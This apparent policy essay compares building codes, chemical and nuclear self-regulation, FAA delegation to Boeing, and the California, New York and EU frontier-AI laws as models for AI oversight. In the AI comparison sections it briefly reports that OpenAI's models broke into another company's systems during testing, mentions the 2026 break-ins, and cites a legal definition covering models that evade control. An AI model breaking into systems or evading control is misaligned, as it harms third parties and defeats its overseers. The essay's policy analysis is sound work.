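Some towns in the area had added rules very similar to FORTIFIED's to their building codes, with local officials as inspectors. On average, houses with a FORTIFIED Roof certificate did more than 50 percent better than houses built to the equivalent local code. The report attributes this to inspection, because FORTIFIED evaluators have to verify every detail, while a local official on a normal schedule may miss some. Inspection can't be the whole explanation, since houses built to the local equivalent of Gold did about as well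 as certified Gold houses.

Evidence from Florida also suggests that inspection matters. *Demonstrating the intensive benefit to the local implementation* (2016) used ratings of how well each local government administered its building code, and found that good local enforcement reduced losses by 15 to 25 percent on top of the effect of the code itself.

### How much of FORTIFIED is voluntary?

By 2025 about 80,000 American homes had a FORTIFIED certificate, and more than 53,000 of them were in Alabama. The other 31 states with certified homes averaged fewer than 900 each, although several have long hurricane coasts. Alabama's lead came mainly from its laws. *Alabama study reveals hurricane resilience programs are paying off* (Aoun Angueira, 2025) describes how the state requires insurers to give owners of certified homes a discount, which can be as much as half of the wind part of the premium.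 The state also offers grants of up to $10,000 to owners who strengthen an existing house.

Grants paid for about 8,700 of the certified homes, or one in six. The state's insurance commissioner takes the rest as a sign that the private market has adopted the standard. He is partly right, because contractors learned the standard on subsidised work and could then sell it to other customers. But owners without grants could still get the discount that the law requires. Suppose an owner pays $2,000 a year for wind insurance, and certification adds $6,000 to the price of a new house. The owner would recover the $6,000 in six years with a 50 percent discount, but in 30 years with a 10 percent discount.

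Insurers might have offered large discounts on their own if they had been sure the standard worked, but many doubted it before Hurricane Sally. Those that had seen good results kept their data private, so the public learned the figures only because the Department of Insurance ordered companies to hand over their claims data.

Awondo, Hollans and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the effects of wind loss mitigation on home value*, found that a home with a FORTIFIED certificate at a typical distance from the coast sells for 6 to 7 percent more. That exceeds the usual cost of certification, which Aoun Angueira puts at 0.5 to 3 percent for a new house. Part of the higher price probably reflects the insurance discount, because a buyer who takes over the certificate can also take over the lower insurance premium. Smart Home America's *Strengthen Your Home Against Storm Damage* puts the discounts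 at 20 to 55 percent in states that have passed laws on them.

Alabama used law to raise *b*, the market's reward in the condition for keeping a safeguard, without making anyone comply. This worked well for a safeguard that mainly benefits the owner and the owner's insurer. It would be harder to do for an AI misuse filter, because the filter mainly protects outsiders and no insurer is already paying for the damage.

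### Turkey's amnesties

Turkey had a modern earthquake code when two large earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there in February 2023, but many of its buildings did not meet it. MyJoyOnline's *Turkey earthquake* cites a 2018 government estimate that over half of the country's buildings, almost 13 million, violated the regulations. Builders often put up housing without permits or avoided inspection, according to Baker Institute's *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*.

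Governments then forgave the violations. Shortly before the 2018 election, the state let owners pay a fine instead of bringing their buildings up to code (The Korea Times, 2023). Turkey has had more than ten such amnesties since 2001, and a draft law for another was awaiting a vote when the earthquakes struck. An amnesty turns the penalty *F* into a fee, and builders who have seen an amnesty about every two years can expect another. Istanbul's mayor said that about 317,000 buildings in the city had benefited from amnesty, according to a legal analysis that argues against granting any more (LSE, 2023).

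The amnesties probably explain fewer of the deaths than much of the coverage implied. Temblor's *Experts discuss building codes* cites a study of Kahramanmaraş, one of the worst-hit provinces, that found about 97 percent of the collapsed buildings predated the major 1997 code revision. Many of them would have been weak even if their builders had followed every rule of the time. A new code doesn't make old buildings safer unless somebody pays to strengthen them, and an amnesty removes one of the few occasions when the state can require this work.

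### Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. Flames spread up the outside of the building through panels and insulation added in a recent refurbishment. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the walls did not meet the building regulations, which required them to resist the spread of fire, but the council's building control department had approved the work.

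Architects and inspectors relied partly on certificates for the materials, and the inquiry found that manufacturers had obtained some of these by misleading the certifiers. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* describes one example. In 2005 a complete wall containing Kingspan's insulation passed a large fire test. The result applied only to the wall tested, but Kingspan marketed the insulation as suitable for any high-rise building and got two certification bodies to support the claim. The inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* notes that such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool".

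The certifiers were supposed to be a check on the manufacturers, who were also their customers. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry's finding that one certifier, the British Board of Agrément, had "an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". The inquiry also criticised the Building Research Establishment (BRE), which ran fire tests. CIBSE Journal's *A disaster waiting to happen* reports that the inquiry found unprofessional conduct and poor science in BRE's work from 1991 onwards, six years before the government privatised it. The commercial pressure that commentators blamed for BRE's decline is therefore only part of the explanation.

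Arconic, which made the panels, rejects the finding against it. In a statement in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* (2024), it says that its product was safe and legal to sell and that it misled nobody. Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024) reports that the inquiry's chairman, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, also named the local building control department and the fire brigade among those that contributed to the disaster. He thought most had done so through incompetence, and some through "dishonesty and greed".

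Every formal step was in place at Grenfell Tower, including official approval of the finished work. If the inspector receives wrong evidence, requiring approval before use can make matters worse, because residents take approval to mean that somebody has checked the building.

### Who writes the code

Companies can also influence a code before it becomes law. In 2019 the New York Times revealed a written agreement between the ICC and the National Association of Home Builders. It guaranteed the builders four of the 11 seats on two important committees, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Secret Deal Helped Housing Industry Stop Tougher Rules on Climate Change*. In return, the builders supported the ICC's codes, which may have made states more willing to adopt them.

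Critics say the agreement helped the builders block rules on energy use and resistance to floods and hurricanes. DNV's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights* points out that the energy code improved greatly in 2009 and 2012 but by only about 1 percent in each of the next two editions. DNV dates the agreement to 2011, which would fit that pattern, but Green Building Advisor's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Homebuilding Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* says the two sides first signed it in 2002. If so, the large improvements happened while it was in force, and the seats alone can't explain the slowdown.

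The International Code Council replies in *The code development process is open, balanced and inclusive* that only government members vote in the final round, and that they have no financial interest in the result. Cato objects that these voters know too little. In the 2019 round, nearly 2,300 of them cast about 370,000 votes, or roughly 160 each, and many had no training in architecture or engineering.

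Pressure on building codes can also favour stricter rules, since a company that makes sprinklers gains from a rule that requires them. Cato cites a trade association survey in which code changes since 2012 made up 11 percent of the cost of new apartments. If stricter rules make new homes too expensive, more people stay in old ones, which are usually less safe.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

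*Building Code*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a building code for AI as a set of minimum standards that a government may turn into law. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a model be released only if an independent audit finds that it meets the standard.

The comparison between building codes and AI safety requirements is sound on incentives. Buyers cannot see a weak misuse filter in an AI system or a missing roof strap in a house, and either flaw can hurt other people too. Builders, like AI developers, compete on price and speed. The certificate of occupancy works because builders cannot complete a sale until they comply, and the same incentive would apply to sellers of other products.

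The comparison with building codes is weaker on what to inspect. Engineers know how wind and fire act on materials, so they can design simple tests. To earn the top fire rating in California, a roof has to go 90 minutes without catching fire while a burning piece of wood, 12 inches square, lies on it in a strong wind. An inspector then only needs to check that the builder used a rated roof. Developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave, and Anthropic could not determine from its own biology tests whether its models had crossed a threshold. An AI inspector would often have to do research because there is no established test to apply.

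Building materials also change slowly enough for a code to keep up. The ICC's three-year update cycle is too fast for many governments, and some large ones still use its 2015 edition. AI can change a great deal in three years. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) discusses a bill that covered models based on both computing power and cost. The cost of training a model at the computing threshold could fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so two measures that once covered the same models would soon cover different ones. A rule could instead apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI each year, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.

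Thousands of local inspectors enforce building codes, and their work is uneven, judging by the Florida ratings and the Alabama claims. AI oversight could avoid this problem because a single expert team could cover the few frontier developers. But few people outside those companies have the necessary skills, and an evaluator with only half a dozen possible clients, far fewer than Grenfell's certifiers had, would have strong reasons to keep them happy.

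Buildings also fail often and visibly enough for people to learn from the failures. Hurricane Irma tested more than a million Florida homes within days, and researchers could count the damaged roofs from the air. Some AI failures are visible too, such as the break-ins of 2026, and developers changed their practices after them. But a filter against biological weapons may face a serious attacker only once or never, so a regulator could have the wrong standard for years without any sign of it.

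The most important check would also have to come earlier for AI than for buildings. An unfinished house endangers few people beyond the building site, so that check can safely wait until the end. But OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing, before any customer had used them. A certificate required only at release would have come too late to prevent that. Building permits and site inspections are closer parallels, and for AI they would mean checks before and during training. The Carnegie Endowment argues that rules should also cover what a developer does apart from any particular model, such as how it guards its research secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff.

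## Chemicals, nuclear power and aircraft: industries that check themselves

Some dangerous industries do much of their own safety checking. American chemical companies adopted a joint safety code after a disaster in India, and for years each member graded its own compliance. Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. In aviation, the government lets a manufacturer's employees carry out part of the certification, an arrangement called delegated oversight. These systems fall between a voluntary commitment and a government inspection, and their records vary widely.

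### Responsible Care

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry launched a voluntary programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that people living far from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for Union Carbide's accident too.

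Such codes usually start this way. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

The association required every member to join the programme, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but not results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

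Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for this. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

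### What a careless company gains by joining

Suppose the reputation a company gains from membership is worth $3 million a year, dues are $500,000, and following the codes properly costs $5 million. A company that joins loses $2.5 million a year if it follows the codes and gains $2.5 million if it ignores them. In the condition for keeping a safeguard, *b* is supposed to be the reward for the safeguard itself, but here companies receive it for being members. Since nobody checks whether they follow the codes, *pF* is close to zero.

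Economists describe two problems with such a programme. The first is adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join. The second is moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once they have joined because membership already protects them from criticism.

King and Lenox add that a common code can act as a smoke screen by making its members look alike. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could tell from the differences which were serious. Membership also works as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can argue in court that it followed accepted industry practice.

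There are reasons to expect such a programme to work anyway. Members meet often, and a chief executive whose company lags behind may be embarrassed in front of the others. Companies can learn cheaper ways to cut waste from each other. A large company such as DuPont may gain by helping weaker companies improve, because it has so much at stake in the industry's reputation. In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) took this favourable view, citing an analysis that attributed the programme's success more to pressure from leading executives than to the threat of expulsion.

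### What happened to emissions

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

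The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. A pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. The researchers then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Companies that polluted more than others of their size and line of business were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. But King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

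After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies, partly because this method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, or had fewer easy improvements left. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

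The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

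Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They also accounted more carefully for companies choosing whether to join. A company may join because it expects trouble over pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it is. To correct for this, they predicted whether a plant's owner would join from the characteristics of the owner's other plants, which should not affect pollution at that plant.

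Their result was no better for the programme. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it with King and Lenox's among the findings that voluntary pollution programmes can be counter-productive, but note that other economists have found such programmes quite effective.

### Accidents and outside certification

The same two economists reached a more favourable result when they studied accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and found that the programme improved safety. According to their slides for *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, accidents in the American chemical industry cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

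The difference between the two results makes sense if members acted in their own interest. An explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, so the company has good reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing one, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If this explanation is right, a programme without sanctions can help companies do what they already want to, but does little about harm to others.

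By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with what it called a modernised management system, and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that a federal document credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

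Certification makes it harder for a company to join a programme and do nothing, because the company no longer grades itself. But a certifier who checks a management system confirms only that the company has suitable procedures, and a company with suitable procedures can still pollute heavily. If the company also chooses and pays the certifier, the certifier has a reason to be lenient, as with the certifiers used by the makers of Grenfell Tower's cladding materials.

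King and Lenox could do their study only because a law required factories to publish their emissions. They think self-regulation may not work without "informed outsiders" who have the power to punish, and note that in many industries outsiders would have no data to examine.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to stricter federal rules. That December the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of chief executives of the electricity companies it inspects.

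*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account of INPO, explains why the companies cooperated. Before the accident, each company had run its plants as an "island unto itself". Afterwards, they all saw that another serious accident anywhere might turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country. A well-run company couldn't protect itself just by being careful, because its future also depended on the worst operator. Its chief executive therefore had a financial reason to care how competitors trained their staff.

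Chemical companies also shared a reputation after Bhopal. But a chemical company can repair that reputation by persuading the public that the industry is safe. King and Lenox argue that a trade association may therefore try to improve public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear operators also cared about public opinion, but one accident could undo the effect of their publicity.

### Inspections, ratings and insurance

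The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked in about 2010, when the institute covered 66 sites with 104 reactors.

INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were engineers and managers from other companies who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site and two weeks there, where its work included watching operators handle simulated emergencies. It then spent another week or two writing its report and discussing it with INPO's president. INPO discouraged checklists because it thought they led people to tick boxes.

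Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference every November, INPO's president took the chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and INPO congratulated them by name at a larger dinner. One former nuclear manager compared this to receiving an Academy Award.

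A bad grade also cost money. The companies insured their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer they owned. The insurer could read the ratings at INPO's office but not copy them, and it charged well-rated sites lower premiums. No company ever left INPO. One that did would probably have lost its cover unless it could show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere. Some researchers now hope that insurers could play a similar role in AI.

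INPO also matched the industry's salaries, so unlike many government inspectorates, it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. The companies funded its 2010 budget of $99 million in proportion to the number of reactors each owned.

Neither the public nor investors learned the grades. INPO's supporters can argue that secrecy made operators more willing to admit mistakes. INPO also circulated the lessons of each inspection to other plants without naming the site. But secrecy meant people living near a badly run plant had to trust the industry to fix it.

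### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO could embarrass an executive, but the legal power to close a plant belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO and the NRC met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant.

The best-known case is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. TMIA's *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by a local watchdog group, reports that an INPO evaluation in December 1984 found "clear evidence of declining performance" and called the problems longstanding. The problems included employees asleep at work. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly blunt letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it.

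INPO's concerns eventually led the NRC to order the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a plan for reopening, which a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the oil spill commission, this was when the rest of the industry realised how much power INPO had.

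The case also shows the limits of peer pressure. Philadelphia Electric's managers had received INPO's warnings for years, but changed course only after the regulator, the NRC, closed their plant. The NRC benefited from INPO's knowledge, and the company could hardly dismiss criticism from its peers as uninformed. Together, INPO and the NRC got the company to change, which neither had managed alone, but it took more than three years from the first finding.

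### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

American nuclear plants became much safer by several measures after INPO began work. They had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reports that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. Rees, who conducted well over 100 interviews, credited INPO with much of the improvement.

Nobody can measure precisely how much INPO contributed to safety. Every operator belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, unlike in the chemical industry. The NRC was inspecting the same plants, and Three Mile Island had frightened their managers. Operators also gained decades of experience and improved their control rooms. Severe accidents are so rare that a run of years without one is weak evidence for any single cause.

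Much of the evidence also comes from people with an interest in INPO's success. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports INPO's president and a former leader's account of its achievements to the oil spill commission. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether a body paid by the industry can be impartial.

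Even so, the account of how INPO worked is convincing because several separate pressures pushed plants to operate safely. A badly run plant faced inspectors who understood it, higher insurance premiums and possible closure, and its chief executive faced embarrassment in front of other chief executives. The chemical industry's programme had much weaker consequences: when a company ignored Responsible Care in the 1990s, its trade association only offered to help.

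### How the FAA delegates to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft's design, through a type certificate, and each finished aircraft, through an airworthiness certificate. It lets approved companies do some of this work on its behalf. Boeing has a unit that does this, which the FAA (2026) describes as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA".

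The main argument for delegation is that the people who know most about a new flight-control system work for the company that designed it, and a government agency would struggle to hire enough of them. Aviation became much safer in the two decades before 2018, while delegation was common, so it did not prevent progress. The danger is that employees who check an aircraft for the government depend on its manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

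### The 737 MAX

Airlines save a lot of money with efficient engines, and Boeing's main rival, Airbus, was selling a new, more efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded by updating the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had larger engines that made it less stable in some unusual situations. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

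Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX after a computer-based course, with no time in a flight simulator. Simulator sessions are expensive, so avoiding them helped to sell the aircraft. Any important new system that pilots had to learn about put that goal at risk. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a plan to downplay MCAS. Boeing rejected a warning light for the system, and pilots' documents did not mention MCAS.

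MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing. In October 2018 a mechanic fitted a faulty replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. On its next flight MCAS forced the nose down, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches would cut power to the tail control. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The following day another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing another 157 people.

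### What the inquiry found

The House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. It blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's main themes, including production pressure, a culture of concealment and conflicted representation, meaning that the employees who acted for the FAA also answered to Boeing.

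The committee described the FAA as a victim of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Democratic staff wrote the report, which acknowledges evidence of poor maintenance at both airlines. But a bad repair should not be enough to bring down a new airliner, and the same software played a critical part in two crashes less than five months apart.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken. A mandate with a powerful penalty had been in force throughout, since Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's approval. But the FAA could withhold approval only over a danger it understood, and it relied on Boeing to explain the aircraft.

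The crashes also count against the view that market incentives are enough when a failure would ruin the seller's product. Boeing had far more reason to fear a crash than most companies have to fear an accident. Governments around the world grounded the MAX, and Boeing lost billions of dollars. But that incentive works only on managers who believe a crash is likely. The savings on training were immediate and certain, and Boeing's managers had wrongly assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction quickly enough.

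### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It limits what the FAA may delegate when a design feature is new and critical to safety, requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and forbids their managers from interfering with that work.

The act has made certification slower and more thorough. The FAA approved a smaller version of the aircraft, the MAX-7, only in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. In its statement, the agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, human factors and crew alerts. It also required changes to the software, the alerts and the engines' anti-ice system.

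These reforms mainly concern design. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The design was sound, but workers had opened the panel during assembly and nobody had put the bolts back.

Delegation does not explain why this aircraft passed its last check, because the FAA did that check itself. The agency had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for every 737 MAX after the 2019 crash, and the Alaska aircraft was only a few months old. A government inspector at the end of the production line can't easily see bolts behind a finished cabin wall, just as a building inspector can't see roof straps once the ceiling is up.

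The FAA responded by limiting how many 737s Boeing could build. This penalty was hard to ignore, because a manufacturer earns most of its money from an aircraft on delivery. The agency first set the limit at 38 a month and had gradually raised it to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

### Oversight of Boeing in 2026

In September 2025 the FAA began allowing Boeing to issue final certificates again. At first the two issued them in alternate weeks, according to an FAA statement that month, which allowed their inspections to be compared. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, they would have found fewer defects than the government's inspectors. Over eight months the two found similar numbers and kinds of problem, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed responsibility for certifying every 737 MAX and 787.

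The comparison is good evidence that Boeing's staff can do the job, but they knew the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors. They may become less strict when the comparison ends and production speeds up. The FAA argues that its inspectors will now have more time for earlier stages of assembly, where they can catch defects such as missing bolts before later assembly work covers them.

The agency can still apply pressure. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, report that Boeing must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line. In November 2026 the Department of Transportation's inspector general, an internal watchdog, began auditing how the FAA itself oversees aircraft makers and their suppliers. The inspector general cited the panel failure and recent reports of shortcomings, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight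 of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Why the nuclear arrangement held

Self-checking seems to work when the checkers are independent and well informed, and when someone outside the industry can punish a company that ignores them.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Boeing before the 2019 grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The company itself | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and the FAA |
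| Who learned the results | The trade association | All the chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | The FAA, as far as Boeing informed it |
| What a bad result cost | An offer of help | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | A refused or delayed certificate |
| Outside threat | Possible new laws | A regulator that could close the plant | A regulator that relied heavily on Boeing |

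Boeing's case shows that a severe penalty is not enough. The FAA formally had as much power over Boeing as the NRC had over Peach Bottom. But the NRC had an independent source of expert information about the plant, while much of what the FAA knew about MCAS came from Boeing, which wanted it approved. Airbus also had no reason to help, because regulators grounded the MAX but not the A320. Nuclear operators, by contrast, were harmed by each other's failures.

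Safety checkers can be independent even within one organisation. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. It then set up a system called SUBSAFE. The managers responsible for a ship's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another office audits compliance. By 2011 the Navy had lost no submarines certified under the system. But the Navy doesn't sell submarines, so its auditors don't face the commercial pressure that Boeing's do.

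Outside threats matter because an industry can otherwise use self-regulation as a substitute for law. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after some of those banks had badly underestimated a fall in house prices. Electricity companies offered a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. The oil spill commission concluded from such cases that an industry's own inspectors should add to government oversight and never replace it.

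Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are few of them, and a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all. After the break-ins of 2026, the White House sought commitments from developers across the industry, not only from those responsible.

AI companies also compete much harder than nuclear operators did. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without threatening its business. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn commercially valuable secrets. The oil spill commission expected the same difficulty with drilling technology and warned that companies would need assurance that cooperating on safety did not break antitrust law. Responsible Care was never separate from the chemical industry's lobbying group, and the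 commission advised the oil industry to keep any safety institute separate from its own.

Independent evaluators can avoid the problem of rivals inspecting each other. The auditors required by the White House Accord could also supply some of the expert information that INPO gave the NRC, but the Accord does not provide a regulator for them to report to if a company's board ignores their findings.

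## Laws that require developers to publish and follow a safety plan: California, New York and the EU

California, the European Union and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for the most advanced models began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to fine companies that break them. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to publish or report their safety plans, test results or incidents, and to follow their own plans.

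### What each law requires

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, and the dangers of using its own models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

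With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see the summaries sent to the office.

New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

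The EU's AI Act is broader and vaguer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of the most advanced models: evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Signing it gives a company less paperwork and more legal certainty, but companies that don't sign must show compliance with the Act another way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

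| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and of smaller models that the EU designates |
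| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of both, where needed to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full versions |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protection for employees who report | For staff who work on these risks | None in the act | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
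| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

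Outsiders cannot always tell which companies the American laws cover, because they can only estimate how much computing power a company used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Only three models on Epoch AI's list exceeded 10²⁶ operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Anthropic had no model in the top group, yet it publishes a document to meet these laws.

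New York's act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody examines the model before accepting the statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Employees are often the only people who can see a breach, so protecting them raises *p*, the chance of detection. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns and must send monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's legislators removed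 similar protections from their bill, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

### Why lawmakers chose disclosure

In 2024 California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a new approach. SB 53 follows their recommendations, and a California State Assembly analysis describes it as "very light-touch".

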